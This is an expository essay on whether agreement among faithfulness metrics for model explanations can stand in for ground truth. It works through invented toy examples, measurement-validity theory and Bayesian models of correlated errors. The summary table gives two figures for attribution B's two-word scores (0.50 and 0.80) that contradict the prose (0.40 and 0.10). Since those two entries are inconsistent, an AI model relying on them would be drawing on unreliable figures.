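# Whether agreement among faithfulness metrics can stand in for ground truth

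## Faithfulness metrics and the missing ground truth

Neural networks and other machine-learning models compute their outputs through a long chain of arithmetic, and people can rarely tell from the arithmetic why a model produced a particular output. Explanation methods give a simpler account of the output, and faithfulness metrics score how accurately that account represents what the model did. The correct account is usually unknown, so researchers often run several metrics and treat agreement among them as a sign that an explanation is right. Whether agreement is good evidence depends on how the metrics work and what they have in common.

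Much of this work concerns feature attributions. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a feature attribution as a list of numbers, one for each input feature, such as a pixel, a word or a column in a table. For example, a classifier might take short film reviews and return the probability that each is positive. It returns 0.90 for "never once dull". Attribution A gives 0.6 to "never", 0.0 to "once" and 0.3 to "dull". Attribution B gives 0.1 to "never", 0.6 to "once" and 0.2 to "dull". A and B cannot both be good accounts of the same 0.90.

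An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately represents the model's behaviour on the input in question. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) adopts this definition, and some papers call the same property fidelity. Faithfulness can matter legally. Shanklin and colleagues note that a United States lender that refuses a loan must state its principal reasons, and that these must be the actual reasons for the decision.

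Plausibility, unlike faithfulness, is how convincing an explanation is to people. Attribution A is more plausible, since any English speaker knows that "never" reverses "dull". But the classifier may not work the way an English speaker does. If "once" appeared mostly in favourable training reviews, the model could be relying on it, and B would be more faithful. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, give the example of a photograph of a car on a road. A model might classify it as a car because of the road. An explanation that highlighted the road would then be faithful, but it would score lower when compared with a box that a person had drawn around the car.

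### The standard metrics

The most widely used faithfulness metrics change the input and measure how the output changes. They remove a feature by deleting it or replacing it with a baseline value, such as zero, black or the dataset mean. Below, f(x) is the model's score for the class it originally predicted, and φᵢ is the attribution of feature i.

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced deletion and insertion curves for images. For deletion, the evaluator removes pixels in order of attribution, most important first, and plots the model's output f against the fraction removed. If the attribution ranks the important pixels first, f drops early, so a small area under the curve is good. For insertion, the evaluator adds pixels to an emptied image in the same order, and a large area is good. Even the original paper defines "removed" differently for the two curves, using a constant colour for deletion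 and a blurred starting image for insertion.

For text, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for language models that justify their predictions, defined a pair of scores. Both apply to a rationale R, meaning a set of words that the explanation marks as important:

- comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R), where higher is better
- sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone), where lower is better

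An attribution becomes a rationale when the evaluator keeps its k highest-scoring words. DeYoung and colleagues set k to the average length of the rationales that human annotators marked in the dataset. They also offer a version that averages the results of keeping the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of words. Converting an attribution to a rationale discards the ranking of the words it keeps. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, show two toy attributions that select the same top two words but rank them in opposite order, and the unmodified scores are the same for both.

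Faithfulness correlation uses the attribution values themselves. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, fix a subset size, draw random subsets S of that size, set the features in each S to their baseline values, and compute

- faithfulness correlation = corr( sum of φᵢ over S , f(x) − f(x with S at baseline) )

across the subsets. A score near 1 means that subsets with large total attribution are also the ones whose removal moves the output most.

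Infidelity comes from Yeh and colleagues, in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019). It treats the attribution as a forecast. For a random perturbation I, subtracted from the input, the attribution predicts an output change of φ·I (each attribution times the matching entry of I, summed), and the metric is the average squared error of that prediction:

- infidelity = average of [ φ·I − (f(x) − f(x − I)) ]², where lower is better

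Correlation and infidelity look like near relatives, but multiplying every attribution by ten leaves the correlation unchanged and can ruin the infidelity.

### Three words worked through

Suppose the film-review classifier returns these probabilities, all invented, when some of the words are missing.

| Words left in | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| never once dull | 0.90 |
| never dull | 0.88 |
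| once | 0.55 |
| (none) | 0.50 |
| never once | 0.45 |
| never | 0.40 |
| once dull | 0.10 |
| dull | 0.08 |

With one-word rationales, attribution A selects "never" and attribution B selects "once". Deleting "never" leaves "once dull" at 0.10, so A's comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. Deleting "once" leaves "never dull" at 0.88, so B's is only 0.02, and A wins easily. Sufficiency is measured by keeping only the selected word. "Never" alone gets 0.40, so A scores 0.50, while "once" alone gets 0.55, so B scores 0.35. Lower is better, so B wins. Sufficiency ranks "never" below a filler word, even though "never" reverses the review's meaning, because "never" doesn't make a review more positive when there is no "dull" to negate.

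With two-word rationales, both results reverse. A now selects "never" and "dull". Deleting them leaves "once", which gives 0.55, and keeping only them gives 0.88, so comprehensiveness is 0.35 and sufficiency is 0.02. B selects "once" and "dull". Deleting them gives 0.50 and keeping only them gives 0.80, so comprehensiveness is 0.40 and sufficiency is 0.10. B now does better on comprehensiveness, and A does better on sufficiency.

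The other metrics can be computed from the same probabilities. For infidelity, if a word is coded as 1 when present and 0 when absent, φ·I is the total attribution of the words removed.

| Metric | Words selected or removed | A | B | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 1 | 0.80 | 0.02 | A |
| Comprehensiveness | 2 | 0.35 | 0.50 | B |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.35 | B |
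| Sufficiency | 2 | 0.02 | 0.80 | A |
| Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | 1 | 1.00 | −0.96 | A |
| Faithfulness correlation | 2 | −0.31 | 0.61 | B |
| Infidelity (lower is better) | 1 | 0.02 | 0.30 | A |
| Infidelity | 2 | 0.13 | 0.04 | B |
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0 to 3 | 0.45 | 0.66 | A |
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 0 to 3 | 0.66 | 0.45 | A |

A scores better on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency when each is averaged over the two rationale lengths. A developer who averages them this way, and computes correlation and infidelity by removing one word at a time, will therefore report that all six metrics favour A. A colleague who just as correctly removes two words at a time will report that the metrics are split.

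The numbers in this example were invented to produce a reversal, but Shanklin and colleagues show that such reversals are possible in general. For any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, there are cases where the two metrics rank a pair of explanations of the same output in opposite orders.

### Why the correct explanation is missing

Comparing A and B with the ground truth, meaning the correct explanation, would settle the matter, but for an ordinary model the ground truth is not known. Anyone who already knew why the classifier returned 0.90 would not need an explanation method.

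The small example also shows that complete information about the model's response to deletions does not determine the right attribution. The table gives the probability for every subset of the three words. Removing "never" lowers the probability by 0.80 and removing "dull" lowers it by 0.45, yet removing both lowers it by only 0.35. Because the effects do not add up, giving each word a single number requires some convention for dividing a joint effect. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) make the more general point that every method defines importance through choices such as the baseline value, so there is no assumption-free attribution to measure the others against. Shanklin and colleagues likewise call faithfulness an incompletely specified relation that people have to fill in for a given use. Ground truth can thus be missing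 because nobody has found it, or because the question does not yet have one answer.

Human annotations are the usual substitute for ground truth, but people who mark the words that justify a label are recording what convinces a person. DeYoung and colleagues, whose benchmark collects such annotations, say that matching them does not establish that the model relied on the marked words. In their results on film reviews, attention weights (numbers that a network uses internally to combine words) matched the annotations better than LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered inputs. The scores were 0.417 for attention and 0.280 for LIME. But LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness, with 0.187 to attention's 0.129. Comprehensiveness itself needs checking, so this does not prove that LIME was more faithful, and someone still has to choose which kind of score to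 believe.

A metric needs validating before anyone relies on it, and so does whatever validates it, which starts a regress. Zhao and Aletras name the lack of access to true rationales as a main challenge in comparing metrics. Validating a metric against human judgement reintroduces plausibility, and validating it against a second metric leaves the second metric to be validated. The remaining option is a model or task built so that the correct explanation is known in advance. Yeh and colleagues did something of this sort for infidelity, reporting that it aligned with human evaluation in a setting where the true explanation was given. Such a result stops the regress for the constructed case, but extending it to other models requires a further argument.

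In measurement theory, reliability is the consistency of a metric's results, and validity is whether the metric measures what it is meant to measure. Faithfulness correlation has a reliability problem, which Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge. It samples only some of the possible subsets, so the estimate may be inaccurate, and a second draw can give a different score. Drawing more samples fixes this but does not make the metric valid. A metric can be perfectly reliable without being valid. One that counted the words with non-zero attribution, for example, would give the same result every time but would have nothing to do with faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues likewise observe that measuring a requirement reliably does not establish that one has specified it appropriately.

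The researchers who introduce a metric and those who survey it can disagree about what it measures. DeYoung and colleagues introduced comprehensiveness to check whether a rationale contains *all* the features needed for the prediction, which is a test for omissions. Subhash and colleagues give essentially the same formula but classify it as a check for false positives, meaning unimportant features wrongly included in the explanation.

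### Agreement in place of ground truth

With no answer key, people fall back on agreement, and they have done so in two ways that are easy to run together.

The older practice compares explanation methods with one another. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) calls this evaluation-by-agreement and traces it to a 2019 paper by Jain and Wallace. Jain and Wallace found that attention weights correlated poorly with gradient-based importance scores, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each input, and they counted this against attention as an explanation. They assumed only that sound measures of importance ought to resemble each other, not that gradients were ground truth. Jukić and colleagues support this assumption by arguing that a trained model can have only one importance ranking for a given decision, so if two methods disagree, at least one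 is unfaithful. Sarpong and Commey would dispute this, since methods with different baselines compute different quantities, which need not match.

Even if the reason is good, it only justifies inferring error from disagreement and supports no conclusion when methods agree. On one of the two classifiers Jukić and colleagues tested, a recurrent network, DeepLIFT and its variant Deep-SHAP agreed perfectly, with a rank correlation of 1.0 on all four text datasets. DeepLIFT's correlation with Integrated Gradients, which is not a variant of it, was between 0.15 and 0.43. The perfect score most likely reflects the close relationship between DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP, and it did not hold on the other classifier. On DistilBERT, a small transformer network, the same pair's correlation fell to between 0.16 and 0.28. A catalogue of evaluation techniques from DFKI, the German artificial-intelligence research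 centre, records the general objection, which it credits to Kumar and colleagues (2020), that checking one explanation method against another may pass on their shared biases.

Agreement among metrics is different from agreement among explanation methods. Metrics agree when they score explanations similarly, even if the explanations themselves are nothing alike. Attribution A can score highest on six metrics when no other method has produced anything like it, and two methods can return identical attributions that score badly on every metric.

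Jukić and colleagues also endorse this second kind of appeal. Having listed the drawbacks of the various ways to test faithfulness, they recommend using them together to "increase the credibility of their collective verdict". Written out, the reasoning is:

1. Several faithfulness metrics favour explanation E.
2. They would be unlikely to do so if E were unfaithful.
3. So E is probably faithful.

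Anyone can check the first premise by running the metrics, though the three-word example is a reason to ask which settings were tried. The second premise, the one at issue, is a claim about how the metrics fail, and running them on E provides no evidence for it.

Current reporting advice does not depend on agreement among metrics standing in for ground truth. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no single metric is authoritative and that researchers should use several, ideally diverse ones, and report where they disagree. This is sensible whether or not agreement is good evidence of faithfulness, because readers can see from a reported disagreement that the result depends on the choice of metric. But their ten-item checklist requires only one faithfulness metric and one stability metric, which measures how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, so a study can comply without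 having a second faithfulness score to compare.

Faithfulness metrics are less diverse than their names suggest. In the three-word example, all the scores come from the same eight model outputs. Averaged comprehensiveness and deletion area are nearly the same measurement, since both record how far the probability falls as words are removed in order of attribution. Several of the outputs are also responses to fragments such as "once dull", which no reviewer would write and which may be unlike anything in the model's training data. If the model behaves oddly on fragments, every metric that uses them is affected. Agreement would count fully as evidence only if the metrics were conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether E is faithful, one metric's result gives no further information about another's.

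## When agreement between measurements counts as evidence

Psychologists who measure personality also lack ground truth. They have no independent way to know how honest a person is, so they can only check an honesty test by comparing its scores with other scores. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, set out which comparisons support a test. Its scores should correlate well with other tests of the same trait (convergent validation) and less well with tests of different traits (discriminant validation).

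### Different methods and different traits

Campbell and Fiske describe every test as a trait-method unit, meaning that its scores vary partly with the trait and partly with the method used to measure it. They cite an early set of ratings in which teachers' intelligence correlated at 0.63 with the quality of their voices. The two are unlikely to be so strongly related in reality, so raters who thought well of a teacher probably rated that teacher highly on everything.

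If two tests share a method, a high correlation between them can come from the trait they measure or from the method, and the correlation alone doesn't show which. Campbell and Fiske therefore require tests that use different methods. They place reliability and validity on one continuum, where reliability is agreement between maximally similar ways of measuring a trait and validity is agreement between maximally different ways. By this standard, recomputing faithfulness correlation with a fresh draw of subsets tests reliability, and comparing averaged comprehensiveness with deletion area is very nearly a reliability test too.

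The method of measurement can have a very large effect on how well measurements agree. Campbell and Fiske reprint data from a 1934 study in which Kelley and Krey measured schoolchildren's traits with classmates' ratings and a word-association test. Classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with the word-association measure of courtesy. The word-association measure had a reliability of 0.28, which accounts for some of the gap. Even so, anyone who saw only the classmates' ratings would have found strong agreement and drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

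To expose such cases, Campbell and Fiske arrange the correlations in a matrix of several traits by several methods, and look for four things:

1. Measures of the same trait by different methods correlate well above zero.
2. These same-trait correlations exceed the correlations between different traits under different methods.
3. They also exceed the correlations between different traits under the same method.
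4. The traits show the same pattern of correlations with one another, whichever methods the researcher uses.

Only the first condition concerns convergence. The other three require a study to measure several traits by several methods, but most of the studies Campbell and Fiske found measured one trait by two methods or several traits by one method. Few of the complete matrices they found met all four conditions.

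Campbell and Fiske want low correlations with other traits partly because anyone who proposes a new trait has in mind some difference between it and the traits already in use, and that difference needs checking too. The George Washington Social Intelligence Test failed this check. In the data that Campbell and Fiske examined, its subtests correlated at 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, but at 0.29 to 0.40 with subtests of general mental alertness that used different kinds of task. The agreement among the social-intelligence subtests was therefore not evidence that they measured social intelligence as a distinct trait.

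A developer could apply the same check to faithfulness metrics. Suppose comprehensiveness and deletion area correlate at 0.8 over a thousand attributions. The developer could also measure how concentrated each attribution is, meaning how much of its total falls on a few features. If both metrics also correlate with concentration at 0.8, their agreement may have little to do with faithfulness. A low correlation with concentration would remove that worry, but the metrics could still agree for other reasons unrelated to faithfulness. Campbell and Fiske accept convergence between two clearly distinct methods as a satisfactory minimum, but discriminant validation has no end point because nobody can compare a measure with every trait it might be measuring by mistake.

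The scheme also assumes that researchers can distinguish the trait being measured from the method used to measure it. Campbell and Fiske concede that this distinction depends on the tester's purpose, since a tendency to agree with every item can distort one questionnaire but be the trait that another is meant to measure. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, a recent extension of their framework, lists ambiguous trait-method distinctions among the obstacles to using the framework's modern statistical versions.

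### Robustness and its imitations

*Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (Wimsatt, 1981) extends the idea from psychological tests to science in general. Wimsatt calls a result robust if it stays the same across several independent ways of deriving, detecting or measuring it. Campbell had already used the word "triangulation" for this practice. For Wimsatt, it also includes finding the conditions under which the result stops holding and explaining why.

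Robustness is attractive because independent methods become less likely to all fail as more are added. If each of m methods fails with probability p, independently of the others, they all fail with probability pᵐ. With p = 0.2, three methods all fail with probability 0.008. A chain of reasoning becomes less reliable as it grows, because all m steps must succeed, which happens with probability (1 − p)ᵐ. Wimsatt concludes that fallible people should prefer many short routes to a conclusion over one long one.

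The pᵐ calculation assumes independence. Wimsatt calls the failure of that assumption illusory robustness, and illustrates it with a dispute in evolutionary biology. Group selection is natural selection acting on whole groups of organisms, and by the late 1970s a series of mathematical models had predicted that it should rarely matter. Michael Wade then bred flour beetles in the laboratory and found that group selection could overpower individual selection across a wide range of conditions. He reexamined twelve of the models and identified five common simplifying assumptions. Every model used at least three of them, and five models used all five. The assumptions were biologically unrealistic, and each one separately weakened group selection.

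The people who built these models worked separately, and some were sympathetic to group selection. Their models differed in many other respects. The errors still weren't independent, and nobody noticed until an experiment of a different kind contradicted their results. Faithfulness metrics can likewise have different authors, names and formulas but share the same crucial assumption.

In a later note on Campbell and Fiske's paper, Wimsatt wonders whether personality research has particular difficulty separating the phenomenon from the tools used to study it, and reports that Fiske agreed. Wimsatt expects trouble for any robustness analysis where this separation fails. The separation is hard to maintain for faithfulness, since some definitions of an important feature amount to "a feature whose removal changes the output", and the metrics also measure importance by removing features and checking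 how the output changes.

### What each extra pass is worth

Probability theory gives a way to calculate how much agreement should count. The calculation is simplest if each metric returns a verdict of pass or fail, as it does when a developer sets a cutoff on its score, and if each explanation is either faithful (F) or unfaithful (U). The likelihood ratio of a result is its probability given F divided by its probability given U. Bayes' theorem says that the odds of F after seeing the result are the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio. For n metrics that all pass an explanation:

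- odds of F after n passes = prior odds of F × P(all n pass | F) / P(all n pass | U)

The joint probabilities can be split up one metric at a time, so the likelihood ratio becomes a product:

- [ P(M₁ passes | F) / P(M₁ passes | U) ] × [ P(M₂ passes | F, M₁ passed) / P(M₂ passes | U, M₁ passed) ] × …

Each factor measures how much evidence one more pass adds to the earlier passes. Under conditional independence, the later factors don't depend on the earlier passes, so M₂ contributes P(M₂ passes | F) / P(M₂ passes | U), as it would if it were the only metric.

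Suppose every metric passes a faithful explanation with probability 0.8 and an unfaithful one with probability 0.2. Each pass then multiplies the odds that an explanation is faithful by 0.8/0.2 = 4. If half of all explanations are faithful, the prior odds are 1, and one, two and three passes raise them to 4, 16 and 64, or probabilities of 0.80, 0.94 and 0.985. If only one explanation in ten is faithful, three passes give odds of 64/9, or a probability of about 0.88.

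### When the metrics share an artifact

A shared artifact is a feature of the test procedure, and not of the explanation's faithfulness, that pushes several metrics to the same verdict. Suppose it affects 10% of unfaithful explanations, and every metric passes all of those. To keep each metric's overall error at 0.2, let the metrics pass the other 90% with probability 1/9, independently of one another, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. Someone who tested any of these metrics alone would find it exactly as accurate as before. The probability that an unfaithful explanation passes all n metrics is now

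- P(all n pass | U) = 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)ⁿ

while for a faithful explanation it is still 0.8ⁿ. With a prior of 0.5, the probability that an explanation is faithful, given that every metric passed it, is:

| Number of metrics, all passing | Conditionally independent | With the shared artifact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.985 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.999999 | 0.52 |

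Adding a second metric slightly strengthens the evidence from a unanimous pass, but each metric after that weakens it. With ten metrics, a unanimous pass leaves the probability that the explanation is faithful barely above the prior, and with eleven, the probability falls below the prior. This is because each metric wrongly fails a faithful explanation one time in five, so a faithful explanation passes all ten with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107. An unfaithful explanation passes all ten with probability 0.100, almost entirely because of the artifact. The likelihood ratio is therefore only about 1.07.

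In this model, eight passes out of ten are better evidence of faithfulness than ten out of ten. A faithful explanation gets exactly eight passes with probability 0.30. The artifact can't produce that result because it makes all ten metrics pass, and an unfaithful explanation without the artifact would almost never pass so many. After eight passes, the probability that the explanation is faithful is above 0.999.

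That contrast is extreme because the model is. It assumes that the artifact affects only unfaithful explanations, that it never fails to produce a pass, and that the metrics wrongly fail faithful explanations independently of one another. Two of these assumptions can be changed to see which results survive:

- If the artifact also affects 10% of faithful explanations, with each metric's error still at 0.2, ten passes give 0.63. As metrics are added the probability sinks towards the prior of 0.5 but never falls below it.
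- If the metrics always fail the same faithful explanations, so that 80% of these pass every metric and the rest pass none, the fall disappears. The probability climbs to 0.89 and stays there.

The fall thus depends on how the metrics err on faithful explanations, which a developer will seldom know. The ceiling holds regardless of those errors. If at least a tenth of unfaithful explanations pass every metric, the likelihood ratio for passing them all cannot exceed 1/0.1 = 10, however many metrics there are. With a prior of 0.5, agreement cannot raise the probability that an explanation is faithful above 10/11, or about 0.91.

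Gunn and colleagues (2016) study the same effect in *Too good to be true*, in settings that include police identity parades. If there is a small chance that the parade is biased, then after enough witnesses have all picked the same suspect, further agreement lowers the probability that he is guilty. A biased parade leads witnesses to pick the suspect whether or not he is guilty, so this case resembles the variant in which the artifact affects both kinds of explanation.

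Philosophers of science have reached related results by modelling unreliable instruments. *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) models an instrument as either fully reliable or a randomiser, which gives a positive report with some fixed probability whatever the facts. In some cases, two positive reports from one instrument support a hypothesis more than two positive reports from separate instruments. With one choice of values, the probability of the hypothesis rises to 0.80 with a single instrument and 0.77 with two. A randomiser would probably have contradicted itself, so two matching reports from the same instrument are a sign that it works.

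They also found cases where another positive report lowers confidence in the hypothesis. In these cases, an investigator uses one instrument to test two consequences of a hypothesis, and both reports are positive. The second report is mainly evidence that the instrument is faulty if the investigator had little trust in it, a faulty instrument would probably report positives anyway, and the consequences were unlikely even if the hypothesis were true. The mechanism is similar to the one in the table.

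The preference for a single instrument is not a reason to count a second run of the same faithfulness metric as further evidence. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects that unreliable sources in science are more often biased than random. For example, a researcher who computes a misleading correlation twice from the same data will get the same number both times. When Claveau replaced sources that report at random with sources that are consistently biased, a second report from a source with the same bias added no evidence. Most faithfulness metrics are more like his biased sources, because a metric that deletes the top-ranked words and reads off the model's output gives exactly the same result each time.

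Claveau's model also has exceptions to the rule that more independence is always better. When he let two sources share their biases only partly, he found cases where greater independence reduced the support from two positive reports, and cases where the second report counted against the hypothesis. All of these cases required very little initial trust in the sources, and once the probability that a source was reliable exceeded 0.18, more independence always helped. Claveau and Grenier later found further exceptions that did not depend on low trust, and they conclude in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* that the principle is at best a rule of thumb.

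### Eliminating rival explanations

Schupbach argues in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* that conditional independence, which is hard to come by, is the wrong requirement for counting agreement as evidence. His main example is Brownian motion, the jittering of small particles in a fluid. Robert Brown saw it in 1827 in the pollen of one plant and wondered whether the grains' unusual shape caused it. He then found the same motion in the pollen of other plants and later in powdered minerals. By the early twentieth century, physicists had also varied the fluid, the container and the lighting. Jean Perrin concluded that the motion must come from movements within the fluid.

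These experiments were far from independent. Many differed in a single detail, and anyone who had seen one kind of pollen jitter would have expected the next kind to jitter too. Conditional independence fails in particular when Perrin's hypothesis is false. If the motion came from a vital force in living matter, for example, a positive result with one pollen would make a positive result with another much more likely. Yet physicists rightly took the series as strong evidence. Schupbach argues that this is because each new experiment could rule out a rival explanation that the earlier ones had not. Trying more plants ruled out the peculiar shape of the first pollen as the cause, and trying minerals ruled out a vital force.

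On this account, a new method adds to the case for a hypothesis H if H predicts that the method will give the same result as earlier ones and some surviving rival predicts that it won't. A matching result eliminates the rival, and the rival's probability goes to the remaining hypotheses. The gain is large if the rival was plausible to begin with and fitted the earlier results well.

The artifact example shows the size of the gain. After two passes, the probability is divided as follows:

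| Hypothesis | Probability after two passes |
|---|---|
| The explanation is faithful | 0.85 |
| It is unfaithful and the artifact made both metrics pass it | 0.13 |
| It is unfaithful and both metrics passed it by ordinary error | 0.015 |

Nearly all the remaining doubt comes from the artifact. Passing a third metric with the same artifact lowers the probability of faithfulness from 0.85 to 0.83, while passing one that is no more accurate but lacks the artifact raises it to 0.96. Passing an ideal check, which every faithful explanation passes and every artifact case fails, raises it to at least 0.98. A developer choosing a third metric should therefore ask which wrong explanations could have passed the first two, and whether they would fail the new one.

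This makes the requirement easier to apply than conditional independence, because it can be met for one named rival at a time. It also makes the argument only as good as the list of rivals. In the group-selection case, a modeller could have varied a dozen assumptions and eliminated a dozen rivals without varying the five that mattered. Schupbach also extends the account to cases where the varied "means" are theoretical models, and Harris (2025) challenges that use in *Robustness Reexamined*. Faithfulness metrics are closer to Schupbach's experimental cases, since an evaluator runs them on an actual classifier and records what happens.

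The philosopher Jacob Stegenga has raised two objections to robustness arguments. In *Rerum Concordia Discors* (2012), he points out that different kinds of evidence often conflict, which leaves no agreement to argue from, and that scientists have no accepted way to combine conflicting results. In *Robustness and Independent Evidence* (2017), he and Tarun Menon argue that methods can rely on different materials and theories without being probabilistically independent, and that such methods can together support a hypothesis less than each does alone.

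Schupbach's account partly answers the point about independence. He agrees that different materials guarantee nothing, and requires only differences that rule out a rival explanation. But a metric can rule out one rival explanation and still share an artifact with the other metrics, so counting the metrics that agree is still unreliable, as the table of unanimous passes shows.

The usual reply to the problem of conflicting measurements is that disagreement is informative too. Wimsatt makes explaining it part of the procedure. Campbell and Fiske list what a researcher should consider when two measures of a trait fail to converge: both may be inadequate, one may be measuring something else, or the trait may not be a single thing. These are sensible suggestions for research, and the last is especially relevant to faithfulness, which may not be one well-defined property. But they don't help a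 developer who must decide today whether to trust an explanation that passed three metrics and failed two, so Stegenga's objection still holds in that case. Explaining conflict after the fact is also risky, because a developer can produce agreement at will by discarding whichever metric disagreed.

### The effective number of metrics

A cruder calculation is useful when metrics return scores and every pair of them overlaps to about the same degree. Suppose each of n scores has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation r. The variance of the average error is then

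- σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With independent errors it would be σ²/n. Setting the first expression equal to σ² divided by an effective number of metrics, and solving, gives

- effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten metrics whose errors are correlated at 0.6 count as 10/6.4, or about 1.6, independent metrics. Adding more barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation, which gives a limit of 1.67 here. At a correlation of 0.3, ten metrics count as 2.7, and the limit is 3.3.

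In this formula, r is the correlation between the metrics' errors, meaning the correlation that remains once it is fixed whether the explanations are faithful. The raw correlation computed from a table of scores can be very different, because it also includes the agreement that comes from both metrics being right. In the conditionally independent example, where each metric is right 80% of the time, the errors are uncorrelated, but the pass-or-fail verdicts of any two metrics correlate at 0.36. Using 0.36 as r would count ten fully independent metrics as 2.4. Finding the right value of r requires knowing which explanations are faithful.

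A single correlation also doesn't show where the metrics' errors overlap. In the artifact example, their errors on unfaithful explanations correlate at 0.44, so the formula gives ten metrics an effective number of 2. But a unanimous pass from those ten is weaker evidence than a pass from one metric. The formula describes how much noise remains in an average score, and it cannot show that a particular pattern, such as all ten metrics passing an explanation, has become suspicious.

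### Whether an agreement table can reveal accuracy

These calculations all took the metrics' accuracy as given. A statistical method called latent class analysis estimates accuracy from the pattern of agreement alone. It assumes that each item belongs to a hidden class, here faithful or unfaithful, and fits the class sizes and error rates to the observed verdicts.

The method has legitimate uses. Dawid and Skene (1979) applied it to the differing answers that clinicians had recorded about the same patients. Their algorithm starts with a guess at each true answer, such as the majority view. It estimates each clinician's error rates against that guess, revises the guess by giving more weight to the clinicians who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. Hui and Walter (1980) used the same kind of model to estimate the error rates of diagnostic tests when no perfect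 test was available.

Whether the method can work at all depends first on a count. Two pass-or-fail metrics produce a table with four cells: both pass, both fail, only the first passes, only the second passes. The four proportions add up to 1, so the table supplies three free numbers. There are five unknowns, namely the share of explanations that are faithful and, for each metric, its probability of passing a faithful explanation and its probability of passing an unfaithful one. Three numbers cannot determine five unknowns, so many different sets of error rates fit the table equally well. In general, n metrics supply 2ⁿ − 1 numbers for 2n + 1 unknowns:

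| Data | Free numbers in the table | Unknowns under conditional independence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 metrics, one population | 3 | 5 |
| 2 metrics, two populations | 6 | 6 |
| 3 metrics, one population | 7 | 7 |
| 4 metrics, one population | 15 | 9 |

The row with two populations describes Hui and Walter's solution. It works if the share of faithful explanations differs between the populations, say two datasets, while each metric's error rates stay the same. Constant error rates are a strong assumption for faithfulness metrics, since a procedure that gives misleading results on long reviews may be harmless on short ones.

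Three metrics supply seven numbers for seven unknowns, so the equations can generally be solved. They have two solutions, which differ only in that the labels "faithful" and "unfaithful" are swapped, and the analyst picks one by assuming that the metrics do better than chance. But the count of unknowns assumes conditional independence. If the metrics' errors are related, the strength of each relationship is another unknown, and the seven numbers no longer determine the answer.

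The estimates can then be wrong without any warning. With unlimited data from three metrics that share the artifact described earlier, the standard model estimates that the metrics pass only 12% of unfaithful explanations, when the true figure is 20%. It gives an explanation that passed all three a 0.998 probability of being faithful, when the correct value is 0.83. These errors arise because the model counts agreement caused by the artifact as evidence of accuracy. The model still fits the table perfectly, because it has seven unknowns to match seven numbers.

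With a fourth metric there are more numbers than unknowns, and the misfit would show up in this example. More metrics do not help against a different problem, which a simple table is enough to demonstrate. Suppose two metrics give these verdicts on a large set of explanations:

| | Metric 2 passes | Metric 2 fails |
|---|---|---|
| Metric 1 passes | 40% | 10% |
| Metric 1 fails | 10% | 40% |

Suppose two metrics agree on 80% of explanations. This could happen if half the explanations are faithful and each metric gives the right verdict with probability a, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so a² + (1 − a)² = 0.8, which gives a = 0.887. An explanation that passes both metrics would then be faithful with probability 0.98.

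In the other world, half the explanations are still faithful, but the metrics respond to something else. They might pass attributions that concentrate on a few features, whether or not the model relied on those features. Half of the faithful attributions and half of the unfaithful ones are concentrated, and each metric detects concentration with accuracy 0.887. The calculation is the same as before with "concentrated" in place of "faithful", so it produces the same table. But here each metric is right about faithfulness half the time, and an explanation that passes both is faithful with probability 0.5, the same as one picked at random.

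If we add a third metric of the same kind, then in either world all three metrics pass 35% of the explanations, all three fail 35%, and each of the six possible splits accounts for 5%. These figures are enough for latent class analysis, which correctly reports two hidden classes of equal size that each metric detects with accuracy 0.887. It would report the same with ten metrics or a million explanations. The metrics are conditionally independent given concentration in one world and given faithfulness in the other, so no test of the model's fit could distinguish the two worlds, and the analyst has to decide whether to label the classes as concentration or faithfulness.

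## The perturbation step that the metrics share

A table of verdicts cannot show what a set of metrics responds to. To find out, a developer has to look at how the metrics work, and Shanklin and colleagues offer a systematic way to do so. They break a faithfulness metric into three parts:

- the comparison: one or more altered inputs x′ on which the evaluator runs the model
- the assessment: a rule for how well the model's response to each x′ fits the explanation
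- the aggregation: a rule for combining the assessments into one score

The table applies this to five of the standard metrics. It reverses the signs of infidelity and sufficiency so that higher is always better.

| Metric | Comparison input x′ | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | x − I, for a random perturbation I | −[ φ·I − (f(x) − f(x′)) ]² | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | x with a random subset S at baseline | The pair: f(x) − f(x′), and the sum of φᵢ over S | Correlation |
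| Comprehensiveness | x without the rationale R | f(x) − f(x′) | Mean (of one value) |
| Sufficiency | R alone | f(x′) − f(x) | Mean (of one value) |
| Insertion area | An emptied input with the top-ranked features restored | f(x′) | Mean |

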